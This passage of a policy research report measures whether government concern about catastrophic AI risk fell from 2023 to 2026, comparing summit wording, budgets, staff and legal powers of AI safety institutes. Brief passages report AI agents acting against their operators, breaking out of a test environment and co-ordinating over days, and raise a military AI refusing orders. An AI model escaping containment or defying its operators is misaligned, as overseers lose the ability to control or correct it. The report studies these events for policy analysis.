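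At the Seoul summit, governments agreed to identify the point at which risks from advanced models would become severe. They made this commitment in a ministerial statement separate from the leaders' declaration, so a researcher who counted only the declaration would miss the most important thing governments said there about catastrophic risk.

The Paris statement uses "safety" four times: in the title of the Bletchley summit, in the phrase "Trust and Safety", in a list of subjects for discussion, and in praise of earlier co-operation on AI safety. Its only use of "risk" concerns the integrity of information. Leaders still mentioned jobs, energy use and market concentration, so concern about catastrophe fell further than concern about AI's other effects. The New Delhi text has even less on danger. Leaders referred to "potential security aspects" without describing any, and used the word "voluntary"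 ten times.

The most alarming sentence in the Bletchley Declaration warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but contains neither "safety" nor "risk", so a word count would miss it unless the list included "catastrophic". The list would also need "control" to capture the declaration's reference to "unintended issues of control". However, "catastrophic" appears only once in the declaration's 1,135 words, even though the summit supposedly marked the peak of the experts' influence.

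Jovan Kurbalija, director of the digital-policy organisation DiploFoundation, wrote in the eTrade for all version of his comparison of the first three texts that "safety" and "risk" had dominated Bletchley and Seoul, while Paris emphasised "innovation", "governance" and the "public good". The counts support part of this. Leaders had largely dropped the language of risk by Paris, but they were already talking about innovation and governance at Seoul. "Innovation" appears three times in each of those two texts, and "governance" appears six times in the Seoul text and five times in the longer Paris one. "Public interest" was new in Paris, appearing five times there and not at all in the Seoul text.

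Kurbalija observed that leaders in Paris only "noted" the voluntary commitments that companies had made on safety. In diplomatic language, noting a commitment is much weaker than endorsing or supporting it, and counting risk words would not detect the difference.

### The G7 before and after 2023

Kraus found that G7 leaders never used the word "safety" in their 2025 statement on AI. That is a count of one word in one text, but Kraus also read earlier G7 documents. The French president François Mitterrand mentioned artificial intelligence in a G7 address in 1982, and the subject then hardly came up again until 2016. From 2016 to 2018, leaders and ministers wrote mostly about AI's benefits, although in 2018 leaders included safety among the issues that industry should address.

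In 2023 the G7 produced a code of conduct asking developers to test their models for biological threats and for the ability to copy themselves. Its 2024 documents discussed both risks and benefits. In their 2025 statement, the leaders wrote mainly about prosperity, and their chief worries were AI's effects on electricity grids and the "risks of disruption and exclusion". A count of the word "risk" would therefore include the 2025 statement, but a person coding the text would see that the danger was partly of having too little AI.

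Over this longer period, 2023 looks more like an exception than a norm that governments later retreated from. Kraus describes the G7's change of tone as a "full circle". The comparison has a weakness, because a code of conduct for developers will naturally discuss danger more than a statement on prosperity. Comparing the leaders' main communiqué from every year would be fairer.

Kraus also quotes a 2025 NATO plan in which "some acquisition and procedural risks" are an "inherent part" of adopting technology quickly. Here NATO was telling its members to accept risk, which adds another possible meaning to the coding scheme.

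### Parliaments and Congress

No known study counts catastrophic-risk language in parliamentary or congressional records from 2023 to 2026. Chueri and Törnberg (2026) come closest in *Meeting the Coming Wave*. They collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and April 2026, found those about AI and work, and used a language model to code whether each speaker described a threat or an opportunity and what they wanted governments to do.

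Attention to AI rose over the period, but speeches on AI and work still made up less than 1 per cent of the total in 2026. Of the responses that speakers mentioned, 55.2 per cent involved investment or help with adopting AI, 21.8 per cent regulation or restriction, 20.6 per cent training and 2.3 per cent compensation. The study uses "threat" to mean dangers to workers, such as unemployment and surveillance, so it cannot show whether fear of catastrophe rose or fell. Researchers could use the same method to study that question if they changed the codes.

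Chueri and Törnberg also found that governing parties were more likely than opposition parties to present AI as an opportunity, after controlling for party family, country and year. A party may therefore sound more optimistic after winning an election even if its politicians have not changed their minds about the danger.

Smaller studies fill part of the gap. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses the themes of six US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. The hearings predate the supposed collapse, and most of the words came from witnesses rather than senators. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) codes 35 statements by African governments and the African Union from 2023 to 2026 for tone and attention to safety. This is closer to the measure needed here, but the sample is small for measuring change from year to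 year.

Other counts measure only whether politicians mention AI, so a speech about using AI to improve harvests would count as much as one about human extinction. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) tracks mentions of AI in the US Congress and the British and Canadian parliaments from 2011 to 2020. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that about 39 speeches in the UN's annual General Debate mentioned AI in 2023, compared with two mentions in 2017.

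In the United States, *What Washington Says About AGI* used a language-model prompt to score what members of Congress had said about AI. It identified roughly 20 of the 535 members (less than 4 per cent) as taking seriously the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Many of the others were thinking mainly about competition with China.

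Members of Congress used catastrophic language about AI in 2025. At a House hearing that June, Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, showed a clip from *The Matrix* and described a "rogue AI army" that had escaped human control (U.S. Congress, 2025). Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, who asked whether any country, including the United States, might lose control of such a system. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many committee members.

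One hearing cannot show how common such language was, but it makes it hard to argue that the language had disappeared from official life. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) records that senators from both parties had already written about the risks of AGI in 2024. The hearing also shows that politicians can use the experts' language for different ends. Krishnamoorthi presented rogue AI as a reason to stop China from dominating the technology, and an American government could respond to that warning by racing ahead. Coders who wanted to measure expert influence would therefore need to record the policy a speaker supports as well as the danger the speaker describes.

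### The return of risk language in 2026

Some of the risk language returned before the AI agent incidents of that summer. In April, a House subcommittee held a discussion that took "a turn toward the existential", according to the Office of Rep. Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026). But members also raised the handling of government data, fake pornography and the possibility that a military AI might refuse to carry out lethal orders. A coder who relied on the page's headline, which mentions fears of "destruction", would classify all of these topics as catastrophic risks.

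By September the language was more direct. On September 3, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), he was the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, House members asked for hearings on the incidents and urged Congress to act before "a much larger catastrophe". LaCasse (2026) found in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that politicians on both sides were making proposals as worries grew that developers were losing control of their models.

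In Britain, Kanishka Narayan's written statement to Parliament on 7 September dealt almost entirely with AI agents that had acted against their operators' intentions. He described agents that broke out of a test environment, and hundreds of agents that co-ordinated over several days. He warned that public safety and national security could be at significant risk if AI advanced faster than the means to "secure, control, or reliably direct" it. He also said existing security measures would almost certainly have prevented the incidents.

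Narayan used "safety" once in about 1,200 words, a rate of 0.8 per 1,000, compared with 5.0 in the Paris statement and at least 1.3 in Vance's speech. He never used "catastrophic". Vance would seem the more worried of the two if only "safety" were counted, but Narayan used "risk" eight times and "control" or "controls" six times. "Control" appears twice in the Bletchley declaration and never in the other three summit declarations.

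Coders would still have to decide whether Narayan was describing a catastrophic risk, since he discussed loss of control but did not mention mass casualties or extinction. His warning would count under a definition that includes any loss of human control, but not under one that requires a very large number of deaths. A team should choose its definition before coding begins, because that choice would determine whether the British statement counted as a return of catastrophic language.

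President Trump's statements that autumn are harder to classify. In September he asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing", and after meeting Xi Jinping in November he said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails". Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that he gave no details. Both phrases imply a danger without identifying it. Counting his references to "super intelligence" would not help, since he uses the term for AI in general.

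The Chinese wording was more specific. In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay entitled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). It warned that frontier models could escape human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten humanity's survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, considered this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative publication. The essay does not commit the government to anything, but the party controls the journal closely, so the wording was probably deliberate.

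### Objections to counting words

Host countries set the theme of a summit, so the effect of a new host can be mistaken for a change in governments' views. CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit* treats France's change of title from "AI Safety Summit" to "AI Action Summit" as the clearest sign of a move towards adopting AI. A draft of the statement dated 30 January 2025, obtained by Transformer, supports attributing the language to the host. It uses "safety" and "risk" in the same way as the final statement, so Vance's speech almost two weeks later did not change that wording, though American officials could have put pressure on France earlier.

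A researcher can reduce this problem by following one government across many settings and checking who signed each text. Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris statement. RUSI quotes Britain's explanation that the statement did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security", so its wording is not evidence that Britain had lost interest in danger. But a year later both countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which contains even less about danger, so a signature is weak evidence of what a government believes.

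Speakers also adapt to their audience. Vance was talking to European leaders whose regulations he wanted to change, while Narayan was answering to a Parliament that had just learned of an incident at the government's institute. European leaders adjusted their tone in Paris too. DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) quotes President Macron's promise to "resynchronize with the rest of the world" on regulation. The best way to limit this effect is to compare the same kind of text over time, such as written ministerial statements to the same parliament. This keeps the audience roughly constant, although events will still affect what ministers have to explain.

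Two British statements also show how "security" can replace "safety" without much change in meaning. After Bletchley, a minister told the UK Parliament that the new institute would build the capacity for "safety testing" of advanced models. In 2026 Narayan described similar work in terms of security, alignment and control. Adding "security" to the word list would capture some of these statements, but it would also pick up ordinary cybersecurity and the institute's own name. Human coding works better because it can recognise the same danger under a different word. It also avoids counting a phrase as vague as the New Delhi leaders' "potential security aspects" as a reference to that danger.

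Some scholars would dispute that fewer references to catastrophe mean less concern about harm. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *The Paris AI Summit*, welcomed the move away from talk of existential threats, even though they considered the summit a missed opportunity. Coding catastrophic and other risks separately addresses this objection, because the results can then show references to one falling while references to the other rise.

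The hardest objection to answer is that governments may not act on what they say. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* notes that their descriptions of AI can shape what counts as a policy problem without reflecting what they do. Official language is still a useful early sign, but it isn't proof of a decision. Researchers can also give more weight to statements that come with a commitment. Narayan mentioned £115 million for AI biosecurity and for a team to respond to incidents involving AI agents, whereas the New Delhi leaders repeatedly stressed that their initiatives were voluntary.

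A statement can also be a concession when it goes against the speaker's earlier position. Sanders already wanted a pause in advanced AI development, so his call for a ban on superintelligence was a fairly small step. Trump's administration was attacking effective altruists that September for spreading AI "doom", so even a vague remark about guardrails was a bigger concession from him.

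## The indicators compared across countries and years

The best-known comparison between the British and American institutes, £100 million against $10 million, uses figures that cover different periods. The £100 million had to fund AISI and the taskforce before it for about two years, while the $10 million is what Congress allows the US centre each year. The ratio between them, 13 to 1 in dollars, therefore overstates the difference in annual funding.

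### Annual budgets in one currency

The table converts pounds to dollars at $1.34 throughout, so exchange-rate changes don't affect the comparison. The rate comes from Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which converts the £120 million that Britain announced in October 2026 to $161 million. The table pairs each British financial year with the US fiscal year that begins six months later.

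| British and US years | AISI | AISI in dollars | US appropriation | Ratio | US total with the technology loan | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023/24 and 2024 | £50m (average) | $67m | $10m | 6.7 | $10m | 6.7 |
| 2024/25 and 2025 | £50m (average) | $67m | $10m | 6.7 | $15m | 4.5 |
| 2025/26 and 2026 | £66m | $89m | $10m | 8.9 | $15m | 5.9 |
| 2026/27 and 2027 | £60m | $81m | $10m (stopgap rate) | 8.1 | $10m | 8.1 |

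AISI's budget has therefore been between four and nine times the US centre's. The first two rows are the least certain because the taskforce probably spent less than half of its £100 million in the first year. The pound was also worth less then, about $1.26, and using that rate would lower the 6.7 to 6.3.

The ratio in the last row could change a great deal. It will be 12 if the Treasury spreads the extra £120 million over four years and Congress repeats its $10 million. It will be just under three if none of the extra British money arrives before April 2027 and Congress grants the president's full request ($27 million by the Institute for Progress's count, $28 million by NIST's).

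In November 2026, an Associated Press story on ABC News described the US centre's $10 million as "about one-eighth" of its British counterpart's annual budget. The Associated Press did not explain the calculation, but it probably used the £60 million that DSIT had planned for 2026/27. That is worth $81 million, or 8.1 times the American figure. The previous year's £66 million would have made the ratio almost nine. The ratio is sound for the budgets it compares, but it leaves out the American loan and the extra £120 million that the chancellor had announced two weeks earlier.

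Converting budgets at exchange rates also doesn't account for a difference in pay. The top of AISI's advertised salary range is £145,000, or about $195,000, almost exactly the salary the Institute for Progress assumed for every employee of the US centre. Most AISI staff earn less than that, so the same sum should employ more people in London than in Washington.

### Adjusting for the size of government

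The US government is much larger than Britain's, so an equal budget would represent a smaller American effort relative to its size. According to the Institute for Progress, the United States would have to spend $850 million a year on its centre to match the share of the total government budget that Britain spends on AISI.

The claim can be checked by dividing AISI's budget by British government spending and multiplying by American government spending. No exchange rate is needed because the pounds cancel. The result depends heavily on the two spending totals, which the Institute did not state beside the claim. The table uses AISI's £66 million budget and rounded spending totals for 2025.

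| What counts as government spending | Britain | United States | American equivalent of £66m |
|---|---|---|---|
| All British public spending; US federal spending | £1.35 trillion | $7 trillion | $340m |
| All levels of government in both countries | £1.35 trillion | $11 trillion | $540m |
| British departmental budgets; US discretionary spending | £650 billion | $1.8 trillion | $180m |
| British departments' day-to-day budgets; US federal spending | £520 billion | $7 trillion | $890m |

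The obvious calculation, in the first row, gives $340 million, 40 per cent of the Institute's figure. Even that comparison is slightly unfair to the Americans, because British public spending includes schools and local services that US states and cities pay for. Including state and city spending raises the result to $540 million. The third row covers only the money that British ministers and the US Congress set in their regular budget rounds, and gives the lowest result.

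Only the last row comes close to $850 million, and it compares budgets that cover different kinds of spending. British day-to-day departmental budgets leave out state pensions, most benefits and debt interest, while the US total includes the federal equivalents. The Institute may have made this comparison or may have used a larger British budget. With the denominators in the first row, the claim would require AISI to receive about £164 million a year, far more than it had in any year to 2026/27. The $850 million figure cannot be reproduced from total government budgets and should not be repeated as fact.

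The Institute's broader point still holds after the correction. AISI receives about £49 of every £1 million the British state spends, while the US centre receives about $1.40 of every $1 million in the federal budget. AISI's share is 34 times as large, a much wider gap than the one between the two budgets in absolute terms. Canada's institute has a smaller budget than the US centre, at roughly US$7 million a year, but its share of federal spending is also much larger than the US centre's, at about C$18 of every C$1 million.

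These shares indicate a government's priorities better than they indicate what its institute can do. Testing whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent costs about as much in Washington as in London, regardless of the size of the government paying for it. The Institute's estimate that the US centre needs $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks is more useful for judging capacity. AISI's £60 million to £66 million is worth $81 million to $89 million.

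### Company spending and free computing

Both institutes have far less money than the companies whose models they test. The Information reported that OpenAI spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025, or about $37 million a day. At that rate, OpenAI would spend AISI's whole 2025/26 budget in less than two and a half days and the US centre's $10 million in about six and a half hours. An institute does not need to match a company's spending, because testing a model costs much less than training one. But companies can pay researchers far more, and they can run many more tests on their own models than any government does.

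AI companies have also begun to support government work. According to HM Treasury, OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in credits for using their models to Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats. That is more than the extra £120 million for AISI, although the two sums are not equivalent because a credit costs a company less than its face value. Counting these credits, a large part of the 2026 increase in resources for AI safety and security in Britain came from the companies.

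Public computing has an even larger effect on the totals. AISI has priority access to programmes worth more than £1.5 billion, which it shares with many other users. Counting their full value as AISI's, spread over five years, would add £300 million a year to its £66 million and raise the ratio to the US appropriation from 9 to 49. If AISI used 5 per cent of the capacity, its share would add £15 million a year and the ratio would be 11. There is no reliable figure for AISI's use of the machines, so it is better to report the access separately than to guess its value.

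Computing resources can also move in a different direction from cash budgets. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the department's June 2025 settlement included £240 million for AISI over several years and a twentyfold expansion of the AI Research Resource, one of the programmes AISI can use. AISI's budget alone shows a small cut in 2026/27, but a measure that included computing might show an increase.

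The United States has a similar programme, the National AI Research Resource, which began as a pilot in 2024. The House science committee voted 29 to 0 in June 2026 to put it into law. However, Roll Call quotes the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, describing it as a way for universities to keep doing advanced AI research, so its computing is not reserved for the US centre.

### Rankings by money, staff and legal power

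The order of the institutes changes with the indicator.

| Body | Money per year | Staff | Legal power over companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | $89m | More than 100 technical staff | None |
| EU AI Office | No comparable figure | More than 140, of whom 36 to 40 work on safety | Can demand information, test models and start a process that leads to fines |
| US centre | $10m, or $15m with the loan | Perhaps 22 to 33, estimated from its budget | None |
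| South Korea's institute | No reliable figure | About 30 planned | None, though a statute provides for the institute |
| Canada's institute | About $7m | No reliable figure | None |

AISI has the most funding, followed by the US centre and Canada's institute. The EU AI Office is not ranked on funding, but its safety unit's estimated pay bill of €4 million to €7.5 million would put it near the bottom. The AI Office may have the most staff overall, but AISI's figure covers only technical staff, so AISI's full headcount could be higher. AISI clearly has the most people working on the safety of advanced models. The AI Office has by far the most legal power, while AISI has the same level as the US and Canadian bodies despite its greater funding.

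A single index would have to combine these rankings, and the choice of weights would decide which body ranks first. If each body were scored out of ten on each indicator, relative to the leader, AISI would get 10 for money, 10 for staff and 0 for legal power. The AI Office would get about 1, 4 and 10, with the first two scores based on its safety unit's pay bill and staff. With equal weights, AISI leads by 6.7 to 5. If legal power counts for half the total and the others for a quarter each, the AI Office leads by 6.3 to 5.

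An index would be just as misleading for comparisons over time. In 2025 ministers removed the word "safety" from AISI's name while its technical team was growing. Scored together, the two changes might cancel out and show no change that year, even though ministers had changed how they presented the institute and kept paying for its expansion. The decline account has to explain this difference between presentation and resources.

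### The record from 2023 to 2026

The table below lists British funding under the year in which the financial year began and American funding under the year in which the fiscal year ended. It separates names and leadership from the other indicators because an institute's name or leadership can change without affecting its resources.

| Indicator | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
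| Language of summit declarations | "Risk" 15.9 times per 1,000 words | 5.9 times | 1.3 times | Not used, but ministers speak of loss of control |
| Names | Both institutes open with "safety" in their names | No change | Both lose it | US centre renamed again |
| Leadership | Technology investor chairs Britain's taskforce | First US director in post | First US director leaves | Two more US directors leave; AISI moves to the prime minister's office |
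| Money | AISI £50m on average; no US centre until November | AISI £50m on average; US centre $10m | AISI £66m; US centre $15m with the loan | AISI £60m plus any early share of £120m; US centre $15m with the loan |
| Staff | One frontier AI researcher at the British department in June | AISI over 30 technical staff; AI Office about 60 in all | AI Office over 125 | AISI over 100 technical staff; AI Office over 140 in all |
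| Law | EU negotiates rules on general-purpose models | AI Act enters into force | Companies' duties under it begin | EU enforcement powers begin |

Language and names follow the predicted path almost exactly at the summits, but less closely elsewhere. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament in December 2025, Narayan (2025) described loss of control as a possibility that many experts take seriously and that "warrants close attention". British ministers had stopped mentioning the danger in titles and communiqués but would still discuss it when an MP asked.

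Leadership changes give a mixed result. The US centre lost its first director soon after Trump took office and went through two more in 2026. In September 2026, the British government made Jade Leung, who had been AISI's chief technology officer, the institute's vice-chair and a security adviser to the prime minister's AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). The American departures fit the account of a decline better than events in London do.

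Money, staff and law do not fit the predicted pattern, since none of them peaked in 2023 or collapsed in 2025. AISI had more money in 2025/26 than its average for the previous two years. The US centre's resources were also higher in fiscal 2025 and 2026 than in 2024, because of the loan. The AI Office grew every year. The closest to a predicted decline is AISI's 9 per cent cut in 2026/27, far below the threshold of a third.

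Adding other safety spending to AISI's budget can create an artificial peak in the British figures. DSIT's *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request puts the cost of the two-day Bletchley summit at £27.7 million, more than two-fifths of AISI's budget for 2025/26. Adding this to AISI's £50 million would give a total of £78 million in 2023/24 and a fall of 36 per cent the following year. That fall would count as a collapse, even though it would only reflect the end of spending on the summit.

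Grants cause a similar problem. At the Seoul summit in May 2024 the British government promised up to £8.5 million for safety research, in a programme that AISI would direct, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government announces £8.5m in grants for AI safety research*. Some or all of that money may have come from the original £100 million, so adding it to the 2024 column could count it twice.

If AI companies double their spending while AISI's budget stays level, its budget relative to theirs halves. A defender of the decline account could therefore argue that steady budgets are not enough. This is a serious concern about whether institutes can keep up, and it makes the plan to maintain AISI's operations until 2030 look worse than a 9 per cent cut suggests. But the relative budget falls because governments fail to respond to the industry's growth, which can happen even when experts have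 as much influence as before, or more.

### How long a decision takes to reach a budget

Budgets and staffing respond slowly to politics, so a figure from 2025 may reflect what ministers believed in 2023. The US appropriation for fiscal 2026 is an example. In 2025 the administration requested an 18.2 per cent cut across the departments and agencies in the relevant bill, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee reported its own version, with slightly more money than the year before, on 17 July 2025. Trump signed the final law on 23 January 2026, according to the budget tracker fedbudgetguy in *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)*. Almost four months of the fiscal year had passed by then, and the centre could still be spending the money in September 2026, more than a year after the Senate committee reported its bill.

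British delays can be longer. The Spending Review of June 2025 set AISI's budget at £240 million for the four years to March 2030, so unless a later government intervenes, a 2025 decision will still determine its budget in 2029. Staff numbers lag even more, because an institute has to receive the money, advertise the posts and clear people to handle sensitive material. The more than 100 technical staff reported in DSIT's accounts for the year to March 2026 were hired partly because of a promise ministers made in November 2023. The European Commission planned in May 2024 to have 140 people and reached that number in 2026.

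Law is the slowest indicator to change, as the EU's long wait for enforcement powers showed. Official language changes almost immediately, which helps explain why the two kinds of indicator diverged in 2025. A minister could drop the word "safety" that February while the researchers AISI had recruited under its old name were still at work.

The lag weakens the evidence against a decline, but much more for some indicators than for others. Staff growth in 2025 proves little about that year's politics, because earlier budgets paid for much of it. Any damage that ministers did in 2025 might not appear in staff numbers until 2026 or 2027. The AI Office's expansion therefore does not prove that the experts still had influence in 2025.

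Most budget decisions, by contrast, have a date, so listing them by the year governments made them, rather than the year the money arrived, largely removes the lag. In 2025 Britain settled on £240 million for AISI, four months after the Paris summit. HM Treasury's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) planned for total departmental budgets to grow by 2.3 per cent across the period, so AISI lost ground relative to the rest of government. Congress was preparing to give the US centre the same $10 million for a third year, and the European Commission proposed more staff and powers for the AI Office. These were a small cut, a standstill and a proposed expansion. Governments made and published these decisions that year, so the lag cannot explain why they show no collapse.

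In November 2023, when attention to the Bletchley summit was at its height, ministers promised to maintain AISI's funding. Judged by the same method, that promise is more likely to reflect the experts' influence than the £100 million announced in April.

### Why money rose in 2026

Two decisions make 2026 look like a turning point: the American request to raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $27 million or $28 million, and Britain's extra £120 million. Catastrophic-risk experts may have persuaded both governments, or officials may have reacted to a jump in what AI models could do in cyberattacks, to that summer's incidents, to public opinion or to rivalry with other countries. The dates rule out some of these explanations for some of the decisions, because the supposed cause came after the decision.

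The American request came first. The National Science Foundation's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) is dated 3 April 2026, and NIST probably sent its request at about the same time, as part of the same presidential budget. US agencies normally start preparing their requests the year before, so officials may have begun planning a larger centre in 2025, when the experts' influence had supposedly collapsed. The request also predates the releases of Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5, whose skill at hacking alarmed officials, and the Hugging Face attack in July, so none of these can have caused it.

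National rivalry fits the request better, because the new money was partly for evaluating Chinese systems and tracking AI progress abroad. It was part of a $173 million request for measurement and standards in critical and emerging technologies, a category that officials associate with competition as much as with danger. Experts may have helped persuade the administration that a testing centre was worth having, but the official reasons do not include their main concern, loss of control.

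By June, when the House science committee debated the centre, lawmakers had also seen how unprepared the government was for the new models. After their release, the White House hastily set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called in the heads of banks. Weeks later, the agency that defends American infrastructure against cyberattacks still had no access to Mythos. Obernolte proposed $100 million a year for the centre on 25 June, before the Hugging Face incident. The incident strengthened his argument, but he proposed roughly the same figure afterwards.

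Measurements by the AI Security Institute (AISI) lend some support to the cyber explanation. AISI found that two Chinese models that anyone can download, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If this trend continues, governments will have less time to prepare between a company's release of a dangerous capability and its wide availability. That gives security officials a strong reason to fund testing, whether or not they worry about extinction. Because both models are Chinese, officials also have a reason to worry about rivalry.

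Britain's decision in October to give AISI another £120 million came after all of these events, so its timing does little to show which of them influenced it. Hürriyet Daily News linked the money to cyber risks and to security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing. But concern about catastrophe had been raised earlier. Westminster Brief records that on 20 May an MP put to Narayan the warnings of leading scientists and Nobel laureates that AI might pose existential risks comparable to nuclear or biological threats. Narayan had just named AISI first among the government's three ways of making AI development responsible.

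The summer's incidents, including AISI's own, are the most obvious change between May and October, and they probably mattered. But Britain also had a different prime minister and chancellor from the ones who settled the £240 million in 2025. New ministers often reopen their predecessors' spending plans, and Andy Burnham had already moved AISI into his own office. That reorganisation could have led to the increase even if there had been fewer incidents.

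Public opinion is harder to treat as a separate cause because it responds to the same events. The Associated Press described growing public anxiety over reports of AI agents out of control, so the incidents may have influenced ministers partly through voters. John Healey, the chancellor, said he shared "the concerns of working people" about AI. Those concerns were largely about jobs, so they explain the £10 million a year for jobs research in the same package better than they explain a larger budget for testing advanced models.

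Rivalry also seems to have played a smaller part in AISI's increase than in the American request. Narayan did say Britain "cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas", and the Treasury added £60 million to a fund that invests in British AI companies. But AISI's £120 million was for testing, research and technical standards, and a country that wanted only to catch up with its competitors would have had better uses for the money.

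Company lobbying complicates all of these explanations. By August OpenAI had asked American policymakers to give the US centre more money and support. In Britain, Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic while still chairing ARIA, the government's agency for high-risk research. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee complained of a clear conflict of interest. AI companies employ many people who fear a catastrophe, but the companies also benefit when governments provide trusted tests of their products. When such a company asks for a larger institute, it may be passing on its scientists' advice or pursuing its own interests, and researchers can't tell which from the date of the request.

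The timing of a budget increase is a poorer test of expert persuasion than of the other explanations, because an incident happens on a particular day, while experts had been warning ministers for years. The warnings may have had no effect until the agents escaped, when officials remembered them and knew whom to call. In that case, the increase required both the incidents and the advice, and it would be a mistake to ask which one caused it. But security officials might also have written the same budget if no catastrophic-risk expert had ever advised Downing Street.

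Events in the United States after the summer show that an incident alone does not guarantee funding. The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary for 2027, published in November, four months after the Hugging Face attack, listed no separate amount for the centre. The White House had responded in other ways. Trump had formally established a "Super Intelligence Force" and asked his science advisers for a report on risks, according to the Associated Press. Neither step appears in the centre's budget, and the White House did not give details of what the new force would do.

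## What the indicators miss and how influence could be measured

A larger budget shows that a government wants more of an institute's work, but it doesn't show who persuaded the government. This problem is especially clear in the United States, where groups concerned mainly with national strength also campaigned for a bigger centre at NIST.

### Who wanted a bigger US centre

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, asked Congress to give the centre $50 million to $100 million a year. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026) justified the request as a way to win the "AI race". Mahmood wanted the centre to spot trends such as AI's growing demand for energy early enough for officials to remove regulations before shortages arose. The centre would also report quarterly on foreign competitors, help companies deal with the government,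 and test models for dangers involving cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

Catastrophic-risk experts would welcome the tests. But Mahmood also wanted the centre to oppose foreign rules that affect American companies, citing the EU AI Act as an example. Yoshua Bengio helped write the code of practice that spells out the act's safety duties, so a bigger American budget could pay for work against a law that catastrophic-risk experts helped shape.

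Support also came from the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank. *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026), published in its magazine, City Journal, argues that the centre has the right focus but needs more capacity. The article appeared on 25 June, the day Jay Obernolte proposed in the House science committee to provide $100 million a year.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a separate laboratory for the Commerce Department, alongside a stronger centre. A small version would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The paper justifies the laboratory mainly by citing exports, technical standards and foreign competition, but the proposed research includes work on interpretability and control that catastrophic-risk experts would welcome.

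These groups may have reached the same conclusion as the experts for their own reasons. Or some people who fear a catastrophe may now be making their case in terms that a Republican administration will accept. Their published arguments can't show which explanation is right, because a sensible advocate would use much the same words either way.

Publication dates provide limited evidence of influence. Mahmood published his paper on 31 March 2026, only days before the president's budget request, so it came too late to have prompted the request for a larger centre. But his think tank could have made the same argument in private months earlier.

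### Advisers with access

Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. Someone holding both posts could learn of a worrying test result and brief the prime minister on it the same day. AISI's budget would look the same if she had never met him. The British government's published lists of ministers' meetings would not include such a briefing either, because they cover meetings with people from outside government.

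The Cabinet Office credits Leung with helping to shape the government's approach to advanced AI. But when Kanishka Narayan thanked her for her work, he also mentioned an AI agreement with Ukraine and AI Growth Zones, which are areas for new data centres. Counting her meetings with the prime minister would therefore overstate his attention to catastrophic risk. A researcher would need to know what each meeting was about, what she recommended and what the prime minister then did.

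Leung gave up both full-time posts for personal reasons and now has advisory roles and a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. Her move would reduce AISI's headcount by one at most, but the experts could lose much more influence than that if her successor as adviser does not share their concerns.

Other appointments changed who could reach the prime minister. In July, *Narayan appointed UK's first Minister for AI* (Sencicle, 2026) reported that Andy Burnham had created a dedicated ministerial post for AI and given it to Narayan. In August, *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (Civil Service World, 2026) reported that Ollie Ilott would run the taskforce in Burnham's office. The experts now had to convince both men, but both also had to promote AI's use in the economy, so the appointments alone are weak evidence of concern about catastrophe.

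Experts can also gain influence well below the level of ministers. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* reports that Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser at AISI, and a colleague there developed training on advanced AI that reached more than 400 civil servants. In Löblová's study of health policy, Polish advocates also trained ministry officials before they won over the minister. A course like Wallich's costs very little, and its effects might not show until one of those officials drafts a policy years later.

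### From Downing Street to Anthropic

Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, was still chairing ARIA when he took his lobbying job at Anthropic. McDonald (2026), the science minister, gave the timeline in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee. Officials learned of Clifford's plan on 31 July and agreed safeguards with him in August. The public heard about the job on 2 September, and he decided to resign from ARIA four days later. Officials therefore spent a month managing a conflict of interest that nobody outside could have known about.

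Clifford stayed on as chair until 6 November so that ARIA could prepare for a successor. During that time he had to withdraw from decisions that might give Anthropic a disproportionate benefit, and ARIA could not agree any partnership with the company. ARIA also had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was applying the safeguards.

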